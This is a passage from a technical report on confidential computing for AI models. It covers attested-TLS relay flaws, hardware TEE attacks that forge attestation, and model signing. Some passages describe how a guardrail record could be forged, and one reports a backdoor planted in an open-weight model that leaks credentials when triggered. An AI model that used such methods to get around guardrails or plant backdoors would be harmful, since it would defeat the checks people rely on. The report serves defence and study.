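An attacker in the middle shares one key with the client and a different one with the server, so a protocol that satisfies the condition prevents relay. The condition has three levels, each for a different key. Level 1 covers the shared secret gˣʸ, and level 2 covers the client's handshake key, which also depends on both sides' opening messages. Level 3 covers the key that encrypts the client's application data. A protocol that satisfies the condition at one level also satisfies it at all lower-numbered levels.

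Intra-handshake attestation can reach level 2 at most. The application key depends on every handshake message through the server's last, including the certificate that contains the evidence, so the evidence would have to include a value computed from itself. The handshake key is available earlier, but before the server has proved its identity. Sardar and colleagues therefore regard level 2 as insufficient.

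### The vendors' replies and the severity of the flaw

The official vulnerability record covers fewer products than some of the press coverage. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mentions Meta's Private Processing, the system that runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast alongside CVE-2026-33697. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The evidence against Meta's and Edgeless's systems comes from the researchers' analysis of their designs and, for Edgeless, also from the company itself.

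According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless published its own advisory on relay attacks in July 2026. They say Meta's updated specification combines a nonce with the server's public key, which would stop the simple nonce relay but not an attacker who has the private key. In September they still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack, which Miladinovic and colleagues take as an argument for formal analysis.

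Cocos AI acknowledged the flaw and later announced, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, a new design that it says reaches level 2. Privasys, another affected vendor, archived its intra-handshake code in September 2026 and moved to attestation after the handshake.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the score reflects a serious loss of secrecy and integrity, but also that the attack needs local access and is complex to carry out. Sardar and colleagues compare the score with the lower scores of several hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unreliable because physical attacks such as TEE.fail have no score. Someone who has extracted an attestation key can forge evidence for any connection, however well the protocol binds evidence to the connection.

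Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem is in how protocols bind evidence to connections, not in the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells a competing design, but the formal results support him on this point. Binding errors also occurred before attested TLS attracted this attention. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes an older Edgeless product that tied a connection's public key to a TPM but not to the TPM's boot measurements. A cloud insider could therefore add their own machine to a customer's cluster.

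### Attestation after the handshake

In post-handshake attestation, the client and the VM complete the TLS handshake before the VM produces evidence. Both sides then derive a value from the session's secrets, and the VM includes it in its report data. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the VM, so the two values differ and the client rejects the relayed evidence. This works even if the attacker has stolen the certificate key, because the two sessions' secrets still differ. The VM can also produce new evidence later in a long session.

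In March 2026, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) presented an updated version of their proposal for a protocol of this kind, which the IETF had discussed at an earlier meeting. Sardar thus co-wrote both the main criticism of intra-handshake attestation and a leading alternative. Others can check his case because he and his co-authors published their formal models, and several vendors confirmed flaws.

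The main practical objection is that an application could use the finished TLS connection before the attestation check succeeds. A bank's program, for example, might send customer records in that interval. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters asks how to prevent this. Gu, Chen and colleagues do so with TLSLatch, which holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. TLSLatch also attests that the server's key-exchange value gʸ came from inside the protected VM, without changes to the application or its TLS software. An attacker who doesn't know y can't compute the session's shared secret.

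The IETF has an active working group for these protocols, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), with an approved charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*). Its March 2026 agenda included both intra-handshake and post-handshake proposals (IETF, *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda*). An older intra-handshake draft was withdrawn by its authors in July, but a successor remained under development. The group's own July draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), sets out what a protocol should achieve without choosing one.

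Post-handshake attestation doesn't stop diversion, because the less secure machine can produce valid evidence for its own session. The verifier also needs to check which machine it is connected to, for example against a list of chip identifiers recorded at delivery. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead adds proof that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. It argues that neither diversion nor relay is a threat if that organisation can prevent physical attacks. This could reassure the bank's customers, but it helps the model owner only if the organisation is someone other than the bank, such as an independent data centre.

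## Why the hardware must be trusted before its evidence

Suppose the bank's server passes every one of the verifier's checks, and the evidence belongs to the model owner's own session. The owner would like to conclude that its approved software is running on that server and that nobody else can read the memory. For that to follow, three more things have to be true:

- Only the genuine chip has the attestation key.
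- The chip recorded the measurements honestly.
- The isolation that existed at the time of the measurement still holds.

An attestation report can't establish that the chip that signed it is trustworthy, because the owner would already have to trust the chip to believe the report. If Intel or AMD added a field confirming that the signing key was still secret, a thief with the key could sign that field too. The manufacturer's certificate shows only that the key belonged to a genuine device when the manufacturer issued it, and AMD's chip certificates last seven years, during which the key could be stolen.

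An attestation report can extend trust from the chip to the software running on it, but the model owner needs some other reason to trust the chip.

### What a valid report does to the odds

Attestation can exclude machines running the wrong software and still admit an attacker with a stolen attestation key. Suppose a key broker receives requests from 1,000 machines. Of these, 900 run approved software on sound hardware, 99 run the wrong software on sound hardware, and one is an attacker's laptop with a stolen key. The verifier rejects the 99 and accepts the other 901, including the laptop. The share of machines with a stolen key rises slightly, from one in 1,000 before the check to one in 901 among those accepted.

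Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of a stolen key after the report = odds before × P(valid report | stolen key) / P(valid report | approved software on sound hardware)

A sound machine with approved software and a competent thief would both almost always produce a valid report. Because both probabilities are close to 1, the odds stay at 1 to 900 however many valid reports the owner receives. The owner might learn something by comparing reports, for instance if the same chip identifier appeared in two cities within a minute, but a careful thief would avoid that.

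Small risks also add up across a fleet. If each accepted host has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, and the hosts are independent, the chance that at least one of n hosts is compromised is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Accepted hosts | Chance that at least one is compromised |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Every host receives the same weights, so an attacker who compromises one host can steal the model. If one host in 10,000 is compromised, a customer who sends a single prompt has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of it reaching that host.

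The figure of 1 in 10,000 is illustrative, and real hosts do not fail independently, because a design flaw exposes every processor of the same type at once. An attacker also does not have to wait for a random host to fail. If the broker accepts any genuine chip, the attacker can buy a server and extract its key in a workshop.

### A copied attestation key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack of this kind in *TEE.fail*. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

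The attack exploits the deterministic memory encryption on servers. The researchers extracted the provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. With this key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any TDX report they chose on an ordinary computer.

Using the forged reports, they then got two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break a GPU key. The attack would still work if the VM's software put a hash of the GPU report in the CPU's signed data, as described earlier, because someone with the CPU's key can compute the hash and sign it themselves.

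A secure attestation key would not have been enough either. On the Secret Network blockchain, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key that the whole network shares by using the interposer to read a private key directly from the application's enclave. They didn't need the machine's provisioning key.

The evidence for AMD is narrower than some summaries suggest. Unmitigated Risk lists AMD among the platforms whose attestation keys the attack extracts, but in the researchers' own summary, the attack on AMD extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM. The VM ran on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus.

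### A genuine signature on a false measurement

An attacker who can make the chip sign a false statement doesn't need to steal its key. Two software-only attacks made AMD processors sign false statements in 2026.

Both attacks interfere with the start-up of SEV-SNP, when the secure processor fills in the reverse map table that records who owns each page of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, gave a malicious host full read and write access to confidential VMs and let it forge their attestation reports.

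The second attack, Mior, became public in November, and *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only. The secure processor completes its start-up without an error, but part of the table remains unprotected. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers then switched on debugging in a VM that had forbidden it and read and changed the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, and the processor then signed reports that described the harmless image.

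The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, as well as an add-on card such as a graphics card. The bank has all of these because it runs the server, and an AI server contains GPUs. AMD's own threat model also allows for a malicious BIOS. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

The researchers say that Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. A model owner who required the Fabricked fix would therefore still have accepted a machine vulnerable to Mior. An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, corrupted the same table in October 2025, and three such attacks in about 13 months give an owner reason to expect another.

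DDRop, an attack from September 2026, forges measurements on Intel TDX. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. TDX can't detect this because it lacks memory freshness protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in today's servers, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

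De Meulemeester and colleagues started a VM of their own, replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one and requested a report. The TDX module returned a valid report with the false measurement. In the bank's case, an insider could do the same with a VM that copies the weights to a disk. The key broker would send that VM the key, so the insider would not need to attack the owner's VM.

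The researchers also attacked other people's VMs. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debugging, after which they copied the VM's memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. The VM kept running, and its attestation status didn't change. This second attack worked only in TDX's default integrity mode. Intel offers a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which it had pointed to as additional protection after earlier interposer attacks. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, that mode doesn't prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of a VM they control, and that forgery is enough to obtain the weights.

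### Isolation that fails after an honest launch

StackWarp, a flaw that became public in January 2026, can be exploited even when the key is safe and the measurement is correct. An attacker who controls the host moves the approved VM's stack pointer while the VM is running. A program uses this pointer to find its working data and the place to continue after finishing a routine. CISPA, the German research institute whose staff found the flaw, stresses that the attacker doesn't need to read any plaintext memory.

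*New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers used the flaw to recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, bypass the password checks in OpenSSH (a remote-login program), and run their own code in the VM's kernel. A later attestation report would still contain the approved launch digest. The flaw affects every server generation with SEV-SNP. AMD has sold these processors since 2021 and released the first fix in July 2025, so for about four years their attestation evidence was less reliable than any verifier could know.

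Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, only reads data. It recovers pieces of a confidential VM's state that remain in the processor's cache, and *SKYFALL* describes reading decrypted microcode the same way. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment by stepping through the VM's execution. The key that decrypts a model's weights must also pass through the registers, unless dedicated hardware handles it.

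A physical device can also turn malicious after start-up. Battering RAM, an interposer for the older DDR4 memory, does so at the flip of a switch, according to its inventors (The Hacker News, 2025). A check that the machine passes at start-up therefore shows little about its state an hour later.

Attackers can also infer secrets by watching how a VM uses the processor's caches. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research on this kind of leak in TDX by leaving the defence to the software inside the VM. The model owner has to write its inference server so that its memory access pattern doesn't depend on secrets. Model weights are at risk as well as prompts and passwords. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

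### What the manufacturers fix

| Attack | Access needed | Processors | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the host | Intel and AMD | None planned by AMD; outside Intel's scope |
| DDRop | One brief visit, then control of the host | Intel and AMD | Physical access, which both manufacturers exclude |
| StackWarp | Control of the host | AMD | Microcode from July 2025 |
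| Fabricked | Control of the host and its BIOS | AMD | Firmware update |
| Skyfall | Control of the host | AMD | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware from November |
| Mior | Control of the host and its BIOS, and an add-on card | AMD | Firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware from December |

Manufacturers treat software attacks as defects. AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity but still released microcode for it before the researchers published. The software attacks named here are on AMD, but Intel has had similar defects. In February 2026, Intel released firmware for several flaws in the TDX module, which it rated as high severity as a group. One of them could let a hypervisor gain privileges it shouldn't have (Intel, 2026).

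After such a fix, the model owner can require the new firmware version, and the evidence regains much of its value. The fix takes time to reach customers. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December, a month after the attack became public, and customers then have to get it from the server maker. Intel calls its version of the process a TCB recovery, and its *Platform Security Guidance* requires all parties involved to deploy the update.

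AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement to the same effect. Intel also declined to register an official vulnerability for two earlier interposer attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, so the weakness will last as long as the current processors do.

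Every firmware version has this weakness, so a verifier cannot avoid it by requiring a minimum version. A machine with an interposer attached can still have the best status in Intel's table, "up to date". That status means only that the operator has installed every fix Intel chose to make, and a model owner can easily assume it means more.

The manufacturers can fairly say that they never promised more, since they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs precisely to remove the need to trust the operator. A model owner who ships weights to a bank uses a TEE for the same reason, and so relies on the hardware for protection that its makers exclude.

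### Signed records of what an AI system did

Attestation at launch shows which software started. Some developers also want execution evidence, a signed record of what the software then did with a particular input. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence for AI agents whose developers won't reveal how they work but claim to filter their answers through a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe or false responses. Without it, a user can't tell whether the guardrail ran.

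Their system produces a record in four steps:

1. The developer places a public program f, which contains the guardrail, in a TEE. The hardware records its measurement m.
2. The program loads the private agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For a question x and a response r, the program computes d = Hash(x, r).
4. The TEE platform signs m and d together.

The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published program, and recomputes d from the conversation. If all three checks pass, the published guardrail handled this response, and the agent stays private.

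Jin and colleagues tested the user's checks by changing a line of the guardrail in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change, but the attacker did not have the signing key in any of these tests. An attacker with the key could write any response r′, compute Hash(x, r′), add the approved m and sign the result without running a guardrail. All three checks would succeed.

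The paper explicitly assumes that Amazon, whose Nitro Enclaves it uses, measures the program correctly and protects the keys. This is reasonable here because the developer, who would gain from a false record, rents the machine and has no physical access to it. If the developer ran the same system on a TDX server in its own office, it would have both a reason to cheat and physical access to the machine.

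Even a genuine record doesn't prove that an agent is safe. In the tests, the content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Its code is public, so a malicious developer can practise getting past it. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass it altogether. The record also doesn't cover the language model, GPT-5.1, which ran outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. Responses and guardrail checks took 34% longer on average than without a TEE, and the rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

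Years of such records show more about what the system did than one record does, provided that the hardware was sound throughout, but they don't provide any more evidence that it was, for the same reason that a thousandth attestation report doesn't. If someone is later found to have copied the key, every record signed with it comes into doubt. An auditor who stored each record on arrival could still rely on those received before the theft, but would have to know when it happened.

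### Other grounds for trusting the hardware

Trust in the hardware has to rest on something that a thief with the key couldn't also produce, such as an inspection of the machine. In June 2024, Apple described how it inspects the servers for Private Cloud Compute, which handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before it seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple checks it again while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the server a certificate only after these checks, and its devices send no data to a server without one.

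Apple's certificate depends on someone having looked inside the machine, whereas Intel's or AMD's shows only that the chip came from the right factory. Inspection addresses one of the attack routes that De Meulemeester and colleagues list for DDRop, where someone plants an interposer or a modified memory module while the server is in transit. A model owner could copy this part of Apple's process if it bought the bank's server, photographed the boards and sealed the case before shipping it.

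An inspection establishes the machine's condition only on the day it takes place, and DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install. After delivery, protection against tampering depends on the seals and the tamper switch, which the bank has plenty of time to study. Apple has less of this problem because it also operates the data centre.

Physical security at the site protects the hardware after delivery. Intel recommended it in response to Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported. Guards, cameras and locked cages make it much harder to install anything, and a rule that nobody enters alone makes it harder still. These measures work for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's building but not every administrator. A model owner can't rely on them if the bank provides the guards.

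The owner therefore needs someone other than the bank to have custody of the server. An independent data centre would work if the bank can let its customer records leave the building. Otherwise, the bank could keep the server on its premises in a locked cage to which only an outside company has the keys. Neither arrangement would stop a government that can order the custodian to give it access, and De Meulemeester and colleagues name compelled access as another route for their attack.

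The owner can also restrict the verifier to a list of enrolled processors and GPUs. Chuang and colleagues suggest this for chips known to be in secure places, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing it. In the earlier calculation, using eight enrolled hosts instead of 10,000 reduces the chance of at least one compromised host from 63% to 0.08%. More importantly, an attacker gains nothing by buying a server and extracting its key, because the server isn't on the list.

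Enrolment takes little effort, and an owner who knows where its model will run has little reason to skip it. But it doesn't work with AMD's provider-wide VLEK certificates, and it doesn't protect against an attack on an enrolled machine. If the bank uses Mior or DDRop on that server, the false report comes from the chip the owner expects.

Evidence of location is meant to show that a chip is in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that TEE projects moved towards such checks after TEE.fail. One conceivable method is to time a machine's answer to a challenge. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. This range is too coarse to identify a building. The method also measures the distance to whichever machine holds the key, and a thief can copy the key to a computer close enough to pass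 the check. A location check that relies on the attestation key is therefore circular in the same way as an attestation report.

The organisation that runs the building can provide better proof of location, signed with its own key. The owner then relies on that organisation's word and on its control of the premises. This can be a good reason to trust hardware at a large cloud provider, but not a server at the bank, because the proof only confirms that the machine is in the building the owner was worried about.

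Independent custody protects a model owner more than the other measures do, because only it keeps the suspected party away from the machine for as long as the weights are on it. Enrolment ensures that the machine in custody is the one that gets the key.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that it stops most attackers even though it is imperfect. Any administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy an unprotected model in an afternoon. If the model is protected and the firmware is current, the administrator needs either an unpublished flaw or physical access and some skill in electronics, and must be willing to use them. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks uneconomic, not impossible. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

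The reply is right about the ordinary insider, and it is also a good argument when the target is customers' prompts. A thief who wants next month's prompts has to keep the attack running next month, on the machines that process them, and risks discovery the whole time. The customer can also move to another provider when something looks wrong.

A thief needs to steal the weights only once. New firmware, a revoked certificate and a new encryption key protect the system from then on, but they don't affect the copy the thief already has. If a server has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk mostly delays a theft.

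The price of the equipment is no longer much of an obstacle either. It fell from an earlier estimate of $170,000 to under $1,000 for TEE.fail, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. The $159 excludes research and labour, but the researchers are publishing their board designs, firmware and attack code, so anyone repeating the attack will have far less research to do. All these sums are trivial compared with a model that cost millions to train. The remaining obstacles are the need for access and the fear of getting caught. Both strongly deter a regulated bank as an institution, but they may deter a single technician with debts less, and an intelligence service hardly at all.

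The extra time is worth more when the weights lose value quickly. A commercial model may be out of date within a year or two, and a theft after that does its owner little harm. For the bank's model, patched hardware, enrolled chips and a contract that allows surprise inspections may therefore be reasonable protection. But if a model could help someone build a weapon or break into critical systems, an old copy remains dangerous even after better models appear elsewhere. The owner of such weights shouldn't send them to a building controlled by a party it suspects, whatever the attestation report contains. It should keep them on inspected machines in the custody of people it has separate reasons to trust, and use attestation there to protect against administrators and intruders who can reach the software but not the hardware.

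## Identifying the model that was loaded

Even if the model owner has good grounds to trust the bank's server and the verifier has accepted its evidence, the approved inference program in the confidential VM will compute with whatever weights it loads. The bank might load an older version, perhaps one the owner withdrew because users could bypass its safety rules with prompts. An intruder might alter the weight files. The bank also has reason to worry, since the owner could deliver a cheaper model than the contract promises.

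### Names and boot measurements

Anyone who can write to the disk can rename a folder from "v1" to "v2", so a name or version tag does not prove which model was loaded. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that people can edit or remove a model's metadata, and that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Two versions of a model often have the same number and size of layers, so the configuration file, which lists these, may not distinguish them. Their weight files may also be the same size.

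The launch digest usually covers the program that loads the weights, but not the weights. To include an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the processor would have to hash about 3.9 million memory pages before the VM could start. Every new version of the model would also change the digest. In any case, the weights arrive encrypted and the VM receives the key only after launch, so the digest can't cover the plaintext.

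The owner therefore needs an artifact digest, a separate hash that identifies one exact set of model files.

### From many files to one digest

Large models come in many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, a public model repository, recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB. A small model might consist of these four, shown with invented and shortened hashes:

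| File | Contents | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| config.json | Number and size of the layers | 7c1e… |
| tokenizer.json | The table that turns text into numbers | 02af… |
| weights-1 | First half of the weights | e94b… |
| weights-2 | Second half of the weights | 51d0… |

Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, describes how to turn such a collection into one signed object:

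1. The owner hashes each file. Several processor cores can work on different files at once.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same text.
4. It hashes the manifest to get a single digest for the whole model.
5. It signs the manifest.

In simplified form,

artifact digest = H(path₁ ‖ H(file₁) ‖ path₂ ‖ H(file₂) ‖ …)

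To check a model, a verifier confirms the signature, hashes the files itself and compares each result with the manifest.

The configuration and tokenizer belong in the manifest because they affect what the same weights produce. For example, swapping the tokenizer's entries for "approve" and "decline" could reverse the model's answer to a loan application without any change to the weights. Signing each file separately wouldn't be enough because, as Red Hat points out, users could then mix signed files, such as the tokenizer from one version and the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid.

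The loader should open only files on the manifest, and only after checking them. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a company that bans pickle, a file format that can run code when loaded. Inside the confidential VM, that code could read the plaintext weights.

### Checking one part at a time

Because the bank controls the disk, a loader that hashes a file there and then reads it again to load it may get the genuine file the first time and an altered one the second. The Coalition recommends checking the model just before the program loads it from disk into memory. This is reasonable on a machine with a trusted disk, but on the bank's server the loader has to hash the copy already in private memory.

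A large model may not fit into the CPU's private memory all at once. The owner can then split the files into blocks, build a hash tree like the one that protects the VM's disk image, and put its root in the signed manifest. The bank's disk can store the rest of the tree, because the loader would compute a different root from an altered hash. The loader reads one block into private memory, checks it against the root, sends it to the GPU, and reuses the memory for the next block. If the tree joins hashes in pairs, each check needs only one stored hash per level.

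A 16 GiB model split into 1 MiB blocks has 16,384 (2¹⁴) blocks, so checking each block requires 14 stored hashes, or 448 bytes. A plain list of all the block hashes would take only 512 KiB, which a single server can easily hold. The tree is more useful when several servers each load part of a model, since each can check its own part against the common root without the full list.

### What a signature adds

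A digest shows whether two sets of files are the same, but not who chose the expected digest. If an intruder replaces both the model and the digest published beside it, the new model will pass the check. A signature on the digest identifies who vouches for it.

The model owner can compute the model's digest itself and put it directly into its verifier's policy. The signature is more useful to the bank because it ties the owner to one exact model, so the bank can prove it if the owner later delivers a different one.

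The Coalition distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain digest, a provenance claim describes the process and data that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a benchmark. The signature on any of these establishes who made the claim but not whether it is true. The Coalition also recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the files in between.

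### The OpenSSF format and its adoption

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. An OMS signature is a separate file that covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other listed files, so publishers can sign a model in any file format without repackaging it.

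The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists the path and hash of each model file. An envelope combines this statement with the signature, and an outer bundle adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate chain.

The format supports several kinds of key:

| Option | What the verifier must already trust | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
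| Bare key | The signer's public key | No certificate shows whose key it is |
| Self-signed certificate | That particular certificate | Nobody else confirms the name on it |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate | A thief can use a stolen key until someone revokes it |
| Sigstore's "keyless" signing | The signer's account and its login provider | Someone who takes over the account can sign |

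In keyless signing, the signer uses a key but doesn't have to keep it. According to *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, the signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures it didn't authorise. A company that prefers its own long-lived key can keep it in a hardware device, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) supports.

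Red Hat demonstrated the check on an IBM model with two billion parameters. Verification succeeded on the signed files and failed after the configuration file was deleted.

Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition, or July 2025, according to Sigstore. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reported that Google was building a prototype. The October 2025 release of the signing software was still labelled "alpha", and PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software, lists Red Hat's April 2026 version as a technology preview. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, and many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where their models came from.

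### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", as Help Net Security reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Under this guidance, companies should first use a signature to confirm that they have the file the developer published, and then test how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

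This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the copy someone tested. Performance tests can also miss tampering. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks.

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using only a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the altered model ran in a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. A user with a trustworthy digest of the original could detect the altered copy. But if a publisher signs a model that already has a backdoor, both the digest and the signature will be correct.

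The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that looks for memorised training examples and unusual attention patterns. It works best on backdoors that respond to a trigger with a fixed output, and Microsoft doesn't claim it finds every kind. It also needs the model files, so the bank can't use it on weights it isn't allowed to read. The model's owner or an auditor would have to run the scan and sign the result together with the artifact digest. The same applies to behavioural test suites such as Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA and Microsoft released in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

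### Tying the weights to attested execution

A signed manifest on the bank's disk describes the model that the VM should load. Evidence of what it did load has to come from the VM itself. One method records the digest in a run-time register:

1. The loader reads the model into private memory and computes its artifact digest.
2. It extends a run-time register with the digest before the model answers any prompts.
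3. The VM requests an attestation report with a new nonce.
4. The verifier confirms from the launch measurement that the approved loader did the hashing, and compares the register with the value it expects.

Intel TDX has such registers, while AMD's SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM for the purpose.

The other method uses a key that decrypts only one artifact. The owner encrypts each version of the model under a different key, using authenticated encryption, which attaches a tag that reveals any alteration. The tag also covers the artifact digest. When the key broker releases the key for version 2, the loader can use it to decrypt only the files that the owner encrypted as version 2.

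The key method suits the owner better because the substitution fails before the VM uses any of the weights. A register that records the plaintext digest can't help the owner decide whether to release the key, since the VM needs the key to obtain the plaintext. However, the key method gives the bank very little assurance about which model was loaded, because decryption would also succeed if the owner had encrypted a cheaper model. The register lets the bank compare the loaded model with the signed manifest before sending customer records. A deployment that has to satisfy both parties should use both methods.

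The owner can also write the expected digest into the VM's image, so that the launch measurement covers it and the loader rejects any other model. Bicakci's design for grant evaluation allows this, since the launch measurement can include a pointer to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The key broker can then check which model the VM will accept before releasing the key, but every new version of the model requires a new launch measurement. Bicakci also includes the prompt template in the list of approved hashes, because different instructions can make the same model behave very differently. His preprint doesn't report a working system.

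### An older model and an altered one

The toy register from the measured boot discussion, which keeps remainders after division by 97, can show what happens when the bank tries to substitute a model. Suppose the approved version 2 has digest 52, an altered copy has 57, and the withdrawn version 1 has 31.

| What the bank supplies | Register value | Result with a separate key per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
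| Version 2 | 52 | Decrypts |
| Altered version 2 | 57 | The tag check fails |
| Version 1 | 31 | The key for version 2 doesn't work |
| Version 2, then version 1 | 90 | Only version 2 decrypts |

In the last case, 5231 = 53 × 97 + 90. A verifier that expects 52 rejects every attempt except the approved one.

The older model is harder to exclude than the altered one because the owner signed it. A verifier that accepts any model with the owner's signature will accept version 1. To prevent this, its policy has to specify the approved digest or require a minimum version number in the signed manifest. The key method has a similar weakness if the owner encrypts all versions under one key, because that key will also decrypt version 1. Even with separate keys, the broker has to stop releasing the key for version 1. A VM that already has that key can continue to run the old model until someone shuts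 it down.

A report doesn't show which models the VM loads afterwards. If the VM loads version 2, produces a report and then loads version 1, the report is genuine and contains 52. The verifier would get 90 only by requesting another report. The measured loader can prevent this by not loading a second model until the VM restarts.

Both methods rely on the loader. If the loader also accepts unencrypted models, the bank can avoid the key check by supplying an unencrypted model. Both methods also rely on the hardware, because someone with a copied attestation key can report a register value of 52 regardless of what the machine has loaded.

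### Quantized copies, adapters and fine-tunes

A model owner often releases the same model in several forms. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. For example, rounding 0.3712 to the nearest multiple of 0.05 gives 0.35. Going from 16 bits per weight to four reduces a 16 GB model to about 4 GB. The quantized files have different hashes from the originals, and nobody can tell from the hashes that one model came from the other.

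The Coalition therefore calls for a new signature whenever someone alters a model. The signer can link the altered model to the original by including the original's digest in the signed record. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature before using the model as input for another, so that the new model isn't derived from a tampered one.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed record for quantized models. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. The record includes hashes of the original model, the quantized model and the conversion tool, along with the rounding errors in each layer. A verifier should reject a model whose errors are unusually large.

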